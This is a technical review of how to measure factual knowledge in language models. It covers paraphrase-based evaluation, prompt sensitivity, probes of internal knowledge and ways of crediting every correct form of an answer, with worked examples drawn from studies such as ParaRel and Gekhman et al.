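# Scoring Language Models Across Many Rephrasings to Tell Prompt Sensitivity from Missing Factual Knowledge

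## Why one wrong answer does not show that a fact is missing

Large language models learn facts about the world while being trained to predict what comes next in very large collections of text. Many will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking questions and counting the right answers, but a model that fails on one wording of a question often succeeds on another. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that this wording did not elicit it. Asking for each fact in many wordings and scoring the answers together is a way to tell the two cases apart.

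### Facts, answer probabilities and probes

Most work in this area breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. A question gives the subject and the relation and asks for the object. "What is the capital of France?" and the unfinished sentence "France's capital city is" are two *wordings* of the same fact.

A language model has no table in which to look the object up. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write it as

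P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Suppose that after some question a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5, then "York" 0.9, then "City" 0.4. The string "New York City" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.18. "NYC" names the same place but is a different string with its own probability. To produce an answer, a program either picks the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely whole answer, because a likely first token can lead to an unlikely string.

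A model's *stated knowledge* is what a tester can measure from its answers and output probabilities. Between input and output, the model also computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which may carry information that never appears in the answer. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from the model's internal representations, and reviews the method's limitations. Gekhman and colleagues train a probe to predict correctness. It takes the hidden state that the model computes for a question together with a candidate answer, and returns a probability that the candidate is right. How well the probe ranks correct candidates above wrong ones is the measure of the model's *internal knowledge*.

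The *knowledge gap* is internal knowledge minus stated knowledge on the same facts. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap in all three models they tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. Their definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording per fact to save computation. It is still unknown how much of the gap comes from using a single wording.

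### One error, two explanations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested BERT with three wordings of a prompt for the maker of DirectX, a Microsoft software package for games and video. BERT is an early Google model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The probabilities below are converted from the log probabilities in the paper.

| Wording | First choice | Second choice |
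|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel (0.35) | Microsoft (0.11) |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft (0.11) | Intel (0.10) |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft (0.17) | They (0.09) |

A tester who used only the top sentence would conclude that BERT does not know who makes DirectX. That result is equally consistent with a model that never learned the fact and one that learned it but has trouble with "developed by". A tester who used only "created by" would conclude that BERT does know, based on a margin of less than one percentage point. Even that correct answer could be a guess, since Microsoft is a fair guess for any piece of software.

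*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls missing facts empty shelves and facts that a model holds but cannot reach lost keys, and points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. In the paper's example, a model may fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. Reversing the fact is a larger change than rewording it, but the ambiguity is the same. The distinction matters in practice because missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while facts the model cannot reach call for changes in later training.

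Testers rarely know what text an ordinary model was trained on. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided this problem by inventing countries and capitals and training a small model on them, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model produced the right capital for 99.5% of the tested facts after "The capital of X is", but for none of them after "- Capital of X:", even with four times as much training on the same sentences. A second model had the same training on these facts but had earlier been trained on *other* facts in five different forms. It answered 97.7% correctly after "- Capital of X:".

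A tester who used only the list-style prompt would have concluded that the first model had learned none of the facts, when it had learned nearly all of them. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. The main model had 410 million parameters, and its training text stated each new fact in a single sentence pattern, whereas a large model's training text usually states a well-known fact in many.

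### The lower-bound argument

Testing facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a benchmark called LAMA. It counted a fact as known if the model put the right word in the blank of a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation and inserted the subjects into it. On the main part, which had 34,039 facts over 41 relations, the larger version of BERT was right 32.3% of the time. Always giving the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

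Petroni and colleagues already described such scores as a lower bound, because they had found both better and worse templates for some relations. They defended using a single template by analogy with a database, which would also return nothing to a user who typed "is-working-for" when the stored label was "works-for". The analogy is limited because English, unlike a database, has no official name for each relation.

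Jiang and colleagues treated the score on any single prompt as a lower bound, because it can understate what the model knows. They reasoned that a model may have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence built around "the birth place of" and then fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___". A correct answer is evidence that the model knows the fact, but it can fail on one prompt and still know it. Better prompts therefore bring the estimate closer to what the model actually knows.

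To find better prompts they took phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and also paraphrased existing prompts automatically. A separate set of facts served to rank the candidates. They then either used the best prompt for each relation or combined many. In the strongest combination, each candidate object y for a subject x received the score

s(y) = w₁ log P(y | x, t₁) + … + w_T log P(y | x, t_T),

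where t₁ to t_T are the prompts and the weights w, which sum to one, come from training on the separate facts. The object with the highest score is the answer.

| Accuracy on LAMA's main part (%) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt per relation | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt found per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Right on at least one prompt | 52.6 | 56.1 |

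Some of these gains came from tiny changes in wording. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about sports positions added 23.2 percentage points for that relation. The bottom row of the table needs more caution than the others because a fact gets credit there if any prompt in the collection succeeds. Someone must already know the right answer to tell which prompt to trust, and every extra prompt is another chance to get the answer right by luck.

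Part of the improvement also reflects the make-up of the benchmark. More than half of the people in its native-language facts speak French, for instance, and a prompt that nudges the model towards "French" will score well. When Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct object equal weight, the gain from combining prompts fell from 8.5 to 3.8 points for BERT-base and from 11.6 to 5.0 for BERT-large. (They had tuned the weights for the ordinary average, which accounts for some of the drop.)

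Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took this objection further. Correct answers set a lower bound on a model's knowledge only if they come from the model, and a prompt tuned on a set of training facts can bring in information from those facts. With tuned prompts, they got some correct answers even from a network with random weights, which holds no facts. They also split LAMA into easy facts, which simple models could predict from the training facts alone, and hard ones. The best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy from 41.5% to 47.0% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 25.6% on the hard ones.

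Untuned prompts can mislead too. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) compared a model's predictions for full sentences with its predictions for the same sentences without the subject. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, so the template alone strongly influenced the answer.

These objections affect only how we interpret right answers. A wrong answer to one prompt is still weak evidence that a fact is missing. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used a more varied set of prompts for each fact and again found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. However, a right answer counts as evidence of knowledge only after some allowance for guessing.

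### Wording, answer form and random sampling

A model's answer can change from correct to incorrect for reasons other than the wording of the question, and a score over many wordings is hard to interpret if it does not separate these reasons.

To isolate the effect of wording, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases checked for equal meaning, using decoding without random draws. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, yet for some models up to 23% of questions received a different label after rewording. Not all of those changes show unstable recall, because some don't involve a right answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 was correct on 9.1% of the original questions and on 6.8% by majority vote over the paraphrases, while its label changed on 21.8%. Even if no question was correct both times,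 changes to or from a correct answer could account for at most 15.9 of those 21.8 points, so about six points must be moves between a wrong answer and no attempt.

A model can also be marked wrong because of the form of its answer. In examples from Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large completes "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" and fails because the benchmark expects "dog". It also fails when it names an Australian politician's party as "Labour", because the benchmark expects "Labor". Rewording the question does not fix this; the scorer has to accept more than one string. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the correct option in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and accuracy rose by about 8% for a model with one billion parameters and about 14% for models with three and eight billion. That probably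 overstates the effect, since the correct option appeared in its highest-scoring paraphrase while the wrong options kept their original wording.

Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the question and answer form stay fixed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared this variation with the effect of wording under the same sampling settings. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, two samples from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Wording had the larger effect in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for either effect. Greedy decoding reduces the variation but does not remove it, as repeated greedy runs of the same wording still differed in 0.2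 to 4.9% of cases.

A tester who draws one random sample per wording cannot tell whether a change in the answer came from the wording or from random sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gives the same warning after finding that 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs came from resampling alone. Those percentages do not carry over to short factual answers, because creative tasks leave far more room for variation.

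Some current studies test several wordings. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) checks whether small language models recognise alternative names for household objects. It puts each name into five templates, including a direct question, a sentence to complete and an instruction to an agent, and counts a persistent failure only when all five answers are wrong. Five wrong answers are much better evidence of a missing fact than one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how different the templates are. In the experiment of Jang and colleagues, the model that had seen only statements scored below 4% on four of eight wordings, for facts it demonstrably had. A tester who used only those four wordings would have concluded that the facts were missing.

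In the full procedure, the evaluator first writes several wordings for each fact, checks that they ask for the same thing, and lists the answer forms that count as correct. The evaluator then runs every wording through the model under one decoding setting, with repeated samples if that setting is random, and combines the results into one score per fact. This score is corrected for guessing, and refusals and grading errors are counted separately from wrong answers. Next, the evaluator scores a probe on the same wordings and answer forms, so that internal and stated knowledge are comparable. For facts that still fail, the evaluator tests whether the model can reproduce them in a passage like its training text and, if the model's hidden states are accessible, examines how different wordings lead to different answers.

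## Building a set of wordings that ask the same thing

Two questions ask for the same fact if they have the same correct answers. The wordings in a set must meet that standard but also differ substantially, because ten near-copies of a sentence test little more than the sentence itself. The way researchers produce the wordings affects what the scores mean. They may write sentence templates by hand, have a language model rewrite each question, or train a model to find rewrites on which another model fails.

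### Hand-written templates

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. Each template, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", gives a wording for every fact in its relation.

They began with one template per relation from LAMA and kept the correct ones among the automatic paraphrases of Jiang and colleagues. They also searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention a known subject together with its object, and turned these into further templates. They wrote the rest themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any template they could not agree on. Each relation has 2 to 20 templates, 8.6 on average. As a check, graduate students judged whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases, and agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of 156 intended paraphrases and 98.3% of 61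 control pairs. The students took a second look at every pair they had disagreed on, which probably raised these figures.

ParaRel's measure of *consistency* is the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer. A relation with n templates gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each fact. Suppose a model completes four templates about who makes DirectX, answering Intel once and Microsoft three times. Three of the six pairs agree, so consistency for this fact is 50%. Four answers of Intel would score 100%, because the measure doesn't depend on whether answers are right. Elazar and colleagues therefore also counted the facts that a model got right on every template. They let models choose only among the objects that occur in the relation, which makes agreement more likely.

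Even so, the most consistent of the seven models tested, BERT-large, reached only 61.1% consistency. It was right on 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original template and on 29.5% with every template. Consistency was 92% for capitals but 44% for ownership. It was also higher for facts that BERT-large got right at least once (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%), so agreement between wordings is some evidence of knowledge, though weak. These models are from 2018 and 2019, so the figures are out of date, but later studies kept the templates and the measure.

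A person can read every template. Each one is also used for many facts, so a bad template is easy to spot by its low score across a whole relation. But the same sentence often does not fit every subject and object.

### What faulty templates do to the scores

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) released ParaRel*, a corrected version of ParaRel. They removed facts with more than one entry for the same subject and relation, such as the SNES-CD, a games console that the data listed under both Sony and Nintendo. They dropped the relation for official languages because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates of this kind. That left 30 relations and 21,830 facts. BERT-large's average consistency hardly changed, at 60% on the corrected set.

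Faulty templates mattered more. Hagström and colleagues flagged them but left them in, so their effect is measurable. Some produce the wrong preposition, as in "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and others produce bad grammar, as in "is France citizen". The table gives consistency in the six affected relations by the number of faulty templates in each pair. Atlas is a model that looks up text passages before it answers.

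| Model | Neither faulty | One faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Atlas-base | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The figures for two faulty templates vary so much between relations that they deserve little weight. The drop in consistency from one faulty template is clearer, and it appears in both the large and the small model. Yet answers still differ between sound templates in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so bad English does not explain all of the inconsistency.

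ParaRel's original check could easily miss these faults because it tested whether two sentences meant the same, and "died at Edinburgh" does mean the same as "died in Edinburgh". One of ParaRel's own examples of inconsistency has this problem. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. Hagström and colleagues later flagged "is native to" as unidiomatic. English speakers use the phrase mostly for plants and animals, which may have led the model to answer Madagascar. A tester should drop such a template when measuring whether the model knows the fact, but has a reason to keep it when measuring how well the model handles users' clumsy wording.

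Translation introduces further errors. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) used five machine translation systems to extend ParaRel to 46 languages, creating mParaRel, which has an average of 9.2 templates per relation. They accepted a translation if at least two systems agreed on it or if it came from Microsoft's system, which native speakers had found reliable in several languages. Native speakers then reviewed samples in 11 languages, judging an average of 16% of the templates wrong and amending another 20%. The corrections raised consistency and accuracy by only one or two points, and only in a couple of languages.

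Fierro and Søgaard also found that English BERT had an accuracy of 39% with a full stop at the end of the sentence and 32% without one. They removed final punctuation everywhere before comparing languages, and it makes sense to do the same when comparing wordings within one language. Consistency also needs to be reported with accuracy, because a model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. Multilingual BERT had a consistency of 52% in Japanese, about the same as in English, but partly because it kept predicting the same frequent word. It gave the right answer to both wordings in only 10% of pairs in Japanese, against 28% in English.

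Larger models are only slightly more consistent. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, consistency rose from 0.67 for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to 0.71 with 65 billion. Looking up text helped more. Atlas-base, which has only 330 million parameters but retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages per question, reached 0.74. Without the passages it fell to 0.60, although this comparison is a little unfair because Atlas wasn't trained to work without them. When every wording of a question came with the same relevant passages, consistency rose to 0.79, so about a fifth of the pairs of wordings still got different answers. Testing a model's own knowledge requires turning retrieval off, since a correct answer may come from the passage.

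### Machine rewriting and its checks

Templates only work for facts that can be written as a subject, a relation and an object. A language model can rewrite any question and fit each rewrite to its subject. But it may change the question's meaning, and it can produce too many rewrites for anyone to check by hand.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had two open models write nine variations for each of 11,469 trivia questions, with instructions to keep the meaning. One variation of "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" replaced "city" with "geographical location". LLaMA 3.1 correctly answered the original with Khartoum but failed on the variation. Razavi and colleagues present this as sensitivity to wording, but "the confluence in Sudan" is a fair answer to the variation and not to the original. The failure is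 therefore not evidence that the model recalls the fact unreliably.

Tighter instructions may prevent some of this. The rewriting prompt in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires the model to identify one central proposition before writing anything, and forbids new sub-questions and related but different questions. Instructions do not guarantee the result, so Faghih and colleagues put every rewrite through a series of checks.

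The pipeline starts with GPT-4.1-mini, which rewrites each question under a randomly chosen cue. Some cues concern structure, such as reordering clauses, swapping in safe synonyms or changing active voice to passive. Others set a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. Without these cues, a model asked for ten paraphrases tends to produce similar ones.

A filter then removes near-copies. It counts the words that a rewrite shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and keeps the rewrite only if the result is below 0.8. "Which city is the capital of France?" shares five words with the six-word question "What is the capital of France?", which gives 0.83, so the filter discards it. "Which city serves as France's capital?" passes easily. Because the filter doesn't compare meanings, it would discard the question about the Niles only for its word overlap of 0.9.

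Each rewrite then goes through two checks on meaning. First, GPT-4.1-mini answers yes or no to whether the two questions are interchangeable, with the same assumptions and the same possible answers. Then BART, a smaller model, tests for *entailment*, which holds when one text follows from another. The rewrite stays only if it scores at least 0.75 in each direction. Both directions are tested because a change in meaning often breaks entailment in only one of them. For example, being a city roughly entails being a location, but being a location does not entail being a city.

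Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% of pairs from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA, the two factual sets, and on 92.4% and 94.6% from two sets of mathematics problems. Even small error rates add up over a set of wordings. If each of eight wordings had an independent 3.1% chance of having drifted in meaning, 22% of questions would contain at least one bad wording. This would barely change an average over wordings, but it could greatly change a score that requires a right answer on every wording.

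The pipeline also uses the same model to write and check the rewrites, so the model can misread a question, write a faulty rewrite, and then approve it because of the same misreading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues tried requiring a second judge to approve each rewrite too. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the number of wordings per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30, and with GPT-5.4-mini it fell to 4.37. Agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

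They conclude that the pattern holds under stricter filtering, which is clearly true for weaker models. LLaMA-3 8B's original label differed from its majority label across paraphrases on 13.7% of questions with one judge and 13.1% with GPT-5 added. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the share fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Part of that drop may come from having fewer wordings, but it still suggests that faulty rewrites can account for a large share of the apparent instability in a model that makes few errors. Paraphrases therefore need stricter checks when the model being tested is better.

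Neither check on meaning tests whether the rewrite is natural English, and ParaRel's reviewers had missed unnatural wording. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to write fluently, which current models usually follow.

### Searching for wordings that fail

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that make another model answer wrongly. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and used about 7,000 questions that the same model could answer in their original form. Training has two stages. In the opening stage the rewriter earns reward for keeping the meaning, according to a judge model, and for differing from its other attempts. In the later stage a rewrite also has to cause an error:

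reward = 1 + d + h if the meaning is unchanged and h > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the rewrite differs from the other attempts, and h scores the answer 0 if it is right, 1 if it partly matches and 2 if it is wrong. An abbreviation of the right answer or a broader category counts as a partial match. So the rewriter can earn reward for a question that only draws a less specific answer, much as "geographical location" did for Khartoum.

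On SimpleQuestions, the dataset that supplied the training questions, one rewrite made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 40.1% of test questions it had answered correctly. With five rewrites, it failed at least once on 86.7%. GPT-5 failed on 9.9% with one rewrite and at least once on 26.0% with five.

None of these numbers estimates how often a model fails on an ordinary rewording. The rewriter was trained to make models fail, and its prompt was written to produce a confusing style, with suggestions that include double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Yu and colleagues gave the same prompt to the untrained models they compared, so the experiment has no neutral rewriter. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B failed 50.8% of the time with a single rewrite from untrained DeepSeek-V3, compared with 45.5% with one from the trained rewriter. The prompt may therefore be responsible for much of the effect.

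The counting method raises the failure rates further. If a question counts as failed when any of five attempts fails, a 40% failure rate per attempt would become 92% if the attempts were independent, so a figure of 87% is less surprising than it looks. The tests also include only questions that the model first answered correctly, so rewording can lower the score but never raise it. Faghih and colleagues recorded changes in both directions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 lost 13.2% of its originally correct answers under a majority vote over paraphrases, but its accuracy rose slightly because it answered other questions correctly that it had first gotten wrong.

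Some of the rewrites also change the question. Yu and colleagues counted a failure only if the judge model had accepted the rewrite as equivalent. The judge accepted 87.5% of single rewrites on TruthfulQA, while people who checked a sample of 100 questions accepted 83%. The gap is small, but rewarding a rewriter for passing one particular judge can push it toward rewrites that the judge wrongly accepts.

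Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses and producing training data. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these rewrites, the share of SimpleQuestions items it got right on every rewrite rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it got right at least once fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. These changes suggest more consistent use of facts the model already had rather than new knowledge. The method is of little use for studying facts that look missing, because it excludes every question the model initially got wrong. To estimate ordinary behaviour, the tester should fix the set of wordings before seeing any of the tested model's answers.

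### Changed questions, added clues and near-copies

Even a careful pipeline lets some bad wordings through, but they can often be detected from the answers. In the table, the example of a clue is invented, and the other two examples come from the cases above.

| Fault | Original | Faulty wording | Sign in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed question | At which city do the two Niles meet? | At which geographical location do they meet? | Even strong models fail on this wording alone, often with answers that fit the new question |
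| Added clue | What is the capital of Australia? | Which inland city is the capital of Australia? | Weak models succeed on this wording and fail on the rest |
| Near-copy | What is the capital of France? | Which city is the capital of France? | Answers to the two wordings almost always agree |

The added clue rules out Sydney, a common wrong answer, because Sydney is on the coast. Grammar can give clues too. ParaRel's "[X] works as [Y]" lacks an article, but changing it to "works as a [Y]" would rule out "actor" and "engineer", which start with vowel sounds.

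Sometimes the subject's name contains a clue to the answer, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia". Hagström and colleagues looked at nine relations in which this is common. BERT-large had a consistency of 0.81 on facts with this overlap and 0.55 on the others; for LLaMA 65B, the figures were 0.86 and 0.76. Every wording contains the clue, so it raises agreement between wordings, and rephrasing can't remove it without removing the subject. The tester has to exclude these facts or report them separately.

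Near-copies distort scores because they count the same construction several times. Suppose a model answers Intel to four nearly identical questions about DirectX and Microsoft, the correct answer, to a fifth that is worded differently. Six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so consistency is 60%, and accuracy is 20%. Counting the four near-copies as one wording lowers consistency to zero and raises accuracy to 50%. ParaRel averages 8.6 templates per relation but only 4.7 different sentence structures, so it has effectively fewer wordings than the template count suggests.

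How much two wordings must differ to count as separate is partly a matter of convention. BERT-large gave the same answer 78.7% of the time for template pairs that differed only in details such as word order or tense, and 67.5% of the time for pairs that differed only in sentence structure. Even tiny changes are therefore informative, though less so than larger ones.

Most of these studies use between five and ten wordings per fact. ParaRel and mParaRel average about nine, with as few as two for some relations. Razavi and colleagues required nine valid rewrites and discarded questions with fewer. Yu and colleagues used five in their main tests and eight in the training experiment. These numbers were either set in advance or determined by how many wordings the building process produced, not calculated from how many a reliable score needs. Since near-copies add little, a tester limited to eight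 wordings learns more from eight different sentence constructions than from two constructions with four variations each.

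## Crediting every correct form of the answer

Models often give a correct answer in a form that differs from the reference answer. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, string matching against the reference answer identified only 19 to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. The rest named the right person or company in another way. Answer forms also matter before the model writes anything, because they share a fixed amount of probability.

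### How a right answer can lose to a wrong one

*Surface-form competition* is the splitting of a model's probability among several strings that mean the same thing. The term comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a model is asked which country in North America has the most people. The probabilities of all the complete answers it could give add up to one, so probability that goes to "USA" is not available to "America".

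| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 |
| USA | 0.25 |
| the United States | 0.20 |
| America | 0.10 |
| All other strings | 0.15 |

"Canada" is the most likely string, so a tester who checks only that string marks the model wrong. But the three names for the right country have a total probability of 0.55, so if the tester sampled answers from the model instead, about 55% of them would name the right country.

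Multiple-choice tests make the problem worse because they list only one string per option, and the test's author may have picked a rare one. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 gives "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A." They also scored two equally good explanations of why a bar closed. The log probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM", which makes the second string about 55 times less likely.

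### Dividing by how common the string is

Holtzman and colleagues proposed to correct for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral lead-in:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain).

Here y is an answer, x is the question, and x_domain is a short text that fits the type of task but leaves out the question, such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the *domain conditional pointwise mutual information*. Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.0002 after x and 0.000001 after x_domain, while "Canada" has 0.30 and 0.01. The ratios are 200 and 30, so "U.S. of A." scores higher even though it is much less probable after the question.

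Across 16 test sets, this score was best or tied for best among the methods compared on 62.5 to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, and the division removes the advantage that common phrases have. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, a much smaller model's accuracy on the same test fell from 71.6% to 61.2%.

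It is less clear that the gains come from removing competition. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues swapped the two halves of each item in COPA, a test about causes and effects. The options then came first, and the model scored the same closing sentence after each of them, so there were no different strings to compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability had done worse than their score. But plain probability did better on the swapped version for only four of the eight models, equally well for one, and worse for three, including the two largest. The swapped sentences are also less natural, which may have hidden some benefit, so the test is inconclusive.

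Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the division lowers the score of an answer the model tends to give to many different questions, even where that answer is right, because it has a high probability after the lead-in. In their tests of six models, the correction always helped when the prompt did not show the options. It usually hurt the strongest models, which did best when they could see the options. The correction is therefore most useful for ranking a fixed list of candidates that the prompt does not show, and it cannot grade an answer that the model writes freely.

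### When competition cannot explain the error

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competition can be ruled out. Add up the probabilities of the listed answers and subtract the total from one. What remains is all the probability that unlisted forms could possibly hold. If it is smaller than the lead of the top answer over the second, competition cannot have changed the prediction:

1 − (sum over listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

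In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would only reach 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

The test can rule out competition but cannot show that it occurred, because the remaining probability may be on strings unrelated to any option. For open questions, the test is usually inconclusive. OPT 30B, which was not trained to follow instructions, passed on only 2.2% of questions from the exam collection MMLU when the prompt showed eight solved examples but no options. It passed on 49.2% when the prompt listed the options as text, and on 88.6% when the options were lettered and the model only had to produce a letter.

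If competition caused most errors, moving probability onto the listed options should raise accuracy. It did for the two strongest models, but for OPT 30B and one of the GPT-3 models, accuracy tended to be highest when the listed options received the least probability. This shows that low probability on the listed options is a poor sign of hidden knowledge. It does not prove that competition was harmless, because showing the options may confuse such models.

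The test gives a clear result for a real case from Gekhman and colleagues, who asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
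| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The listed answers add up to 0.774, which leaves 0.226. "BMW" leads "Volvo" by 0.749. If all the remaining probability went to other names for Volvo, the right answer would reach 0.238, still below "BMW". The model's output therefore favours BMW for this wording, and a longer list of answer forms would not change that, though a different wording of the question might.

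Answer forms affect the size of the knowledge gap in this example. Gekhman and colleagues score a question by the share of pairs in which a correct answer ranks above a wrong one. Two correct and four wrong strings make eight pairs. Output probability ranks three of them correctly and the probe ranks all eight correctly, a gap of 0.625. But six of the eight pairs are repeats, created by different names for the same companies and by the phrase "BMW engines". If each company counts once, by its best-scoring name, only two pairs remain, Volvo against BMW and Volvo against Stellantis. Output probability ranks one correctly and the probe ranks both correctly, so the gap shrinks only to 0.5.

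### When one string begins another

Adding up the probabilities of correct answers counts some probability twice if one answer is the beginning of another. Suppose a model gives "New York" a probability of 0.45 and then continues with "City" 40% of the time. "New York City" has a probability of 0.18, but this is already part of the 0.45, so adding the two to get 0.63 overstates the total. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed one as long as no listed string begins another. At most 24 of their 1,140 MMLU questions violated this condition, but lists of names for the same person or place will violate it far more often.

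The remedy is to multiply each string's probability by the probability that the model stops there. If "New York" has a probability of 0.45 and the model stops there half of the time, that exact answer has a probability of 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses such a factor for numerical ratings, so that "1" gets no credit when the model continues to "12".

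When two strings name the same thing, counting only the shorter one is usually enough. This does not work for Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, which are different countries, so the tester needs the stopping factor for them. Gekhman and colleagues' formula omits this factor. In the Volvo example, the omission could change the result by only 0.001, the probability of "BMW Group".

### Sum, best form or judge

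A tester can credit several answer forms in three main ways. In the table, a₁ to a_k are the listed forms of the right answer, and P(a) is the model's probability of giving form a after the question. In the bottom row, r₁ to r_N are answers drawn at random from the model, and J(r) is 1 if a judge accepts r as correct and 0 if not.

| Rule | Score | Result in the Canada example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | P(a₁) + … + P(a_k) | 0.55 against 0.30, so right |
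| Best form | The largest of P(a₁), …, P(a_k) | 0.25 against 0.30, so wrong |
| Judge | (J(r₁) + … + J(r_N)) / N | About 55% of answers right |

Summing the probabilities of all correct forms directly fixes the problem of split probability, but it requires a complete list of forms, which testers rarely have. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability that falls outside every listed answer. Reporting this number shows readers how much probability the list could be missing.

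A sum also favours whichever answer has more forms on the list. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of forms before taking the logarithm. However, each rare form on the list then lowers the score. In the Canada example, the United States would score 0.55 / 3, or 0.18, which is lower than Canada's score. Adding "U.S. of A." with a probability near zero would lower this to 0.14, even though the model is the same.

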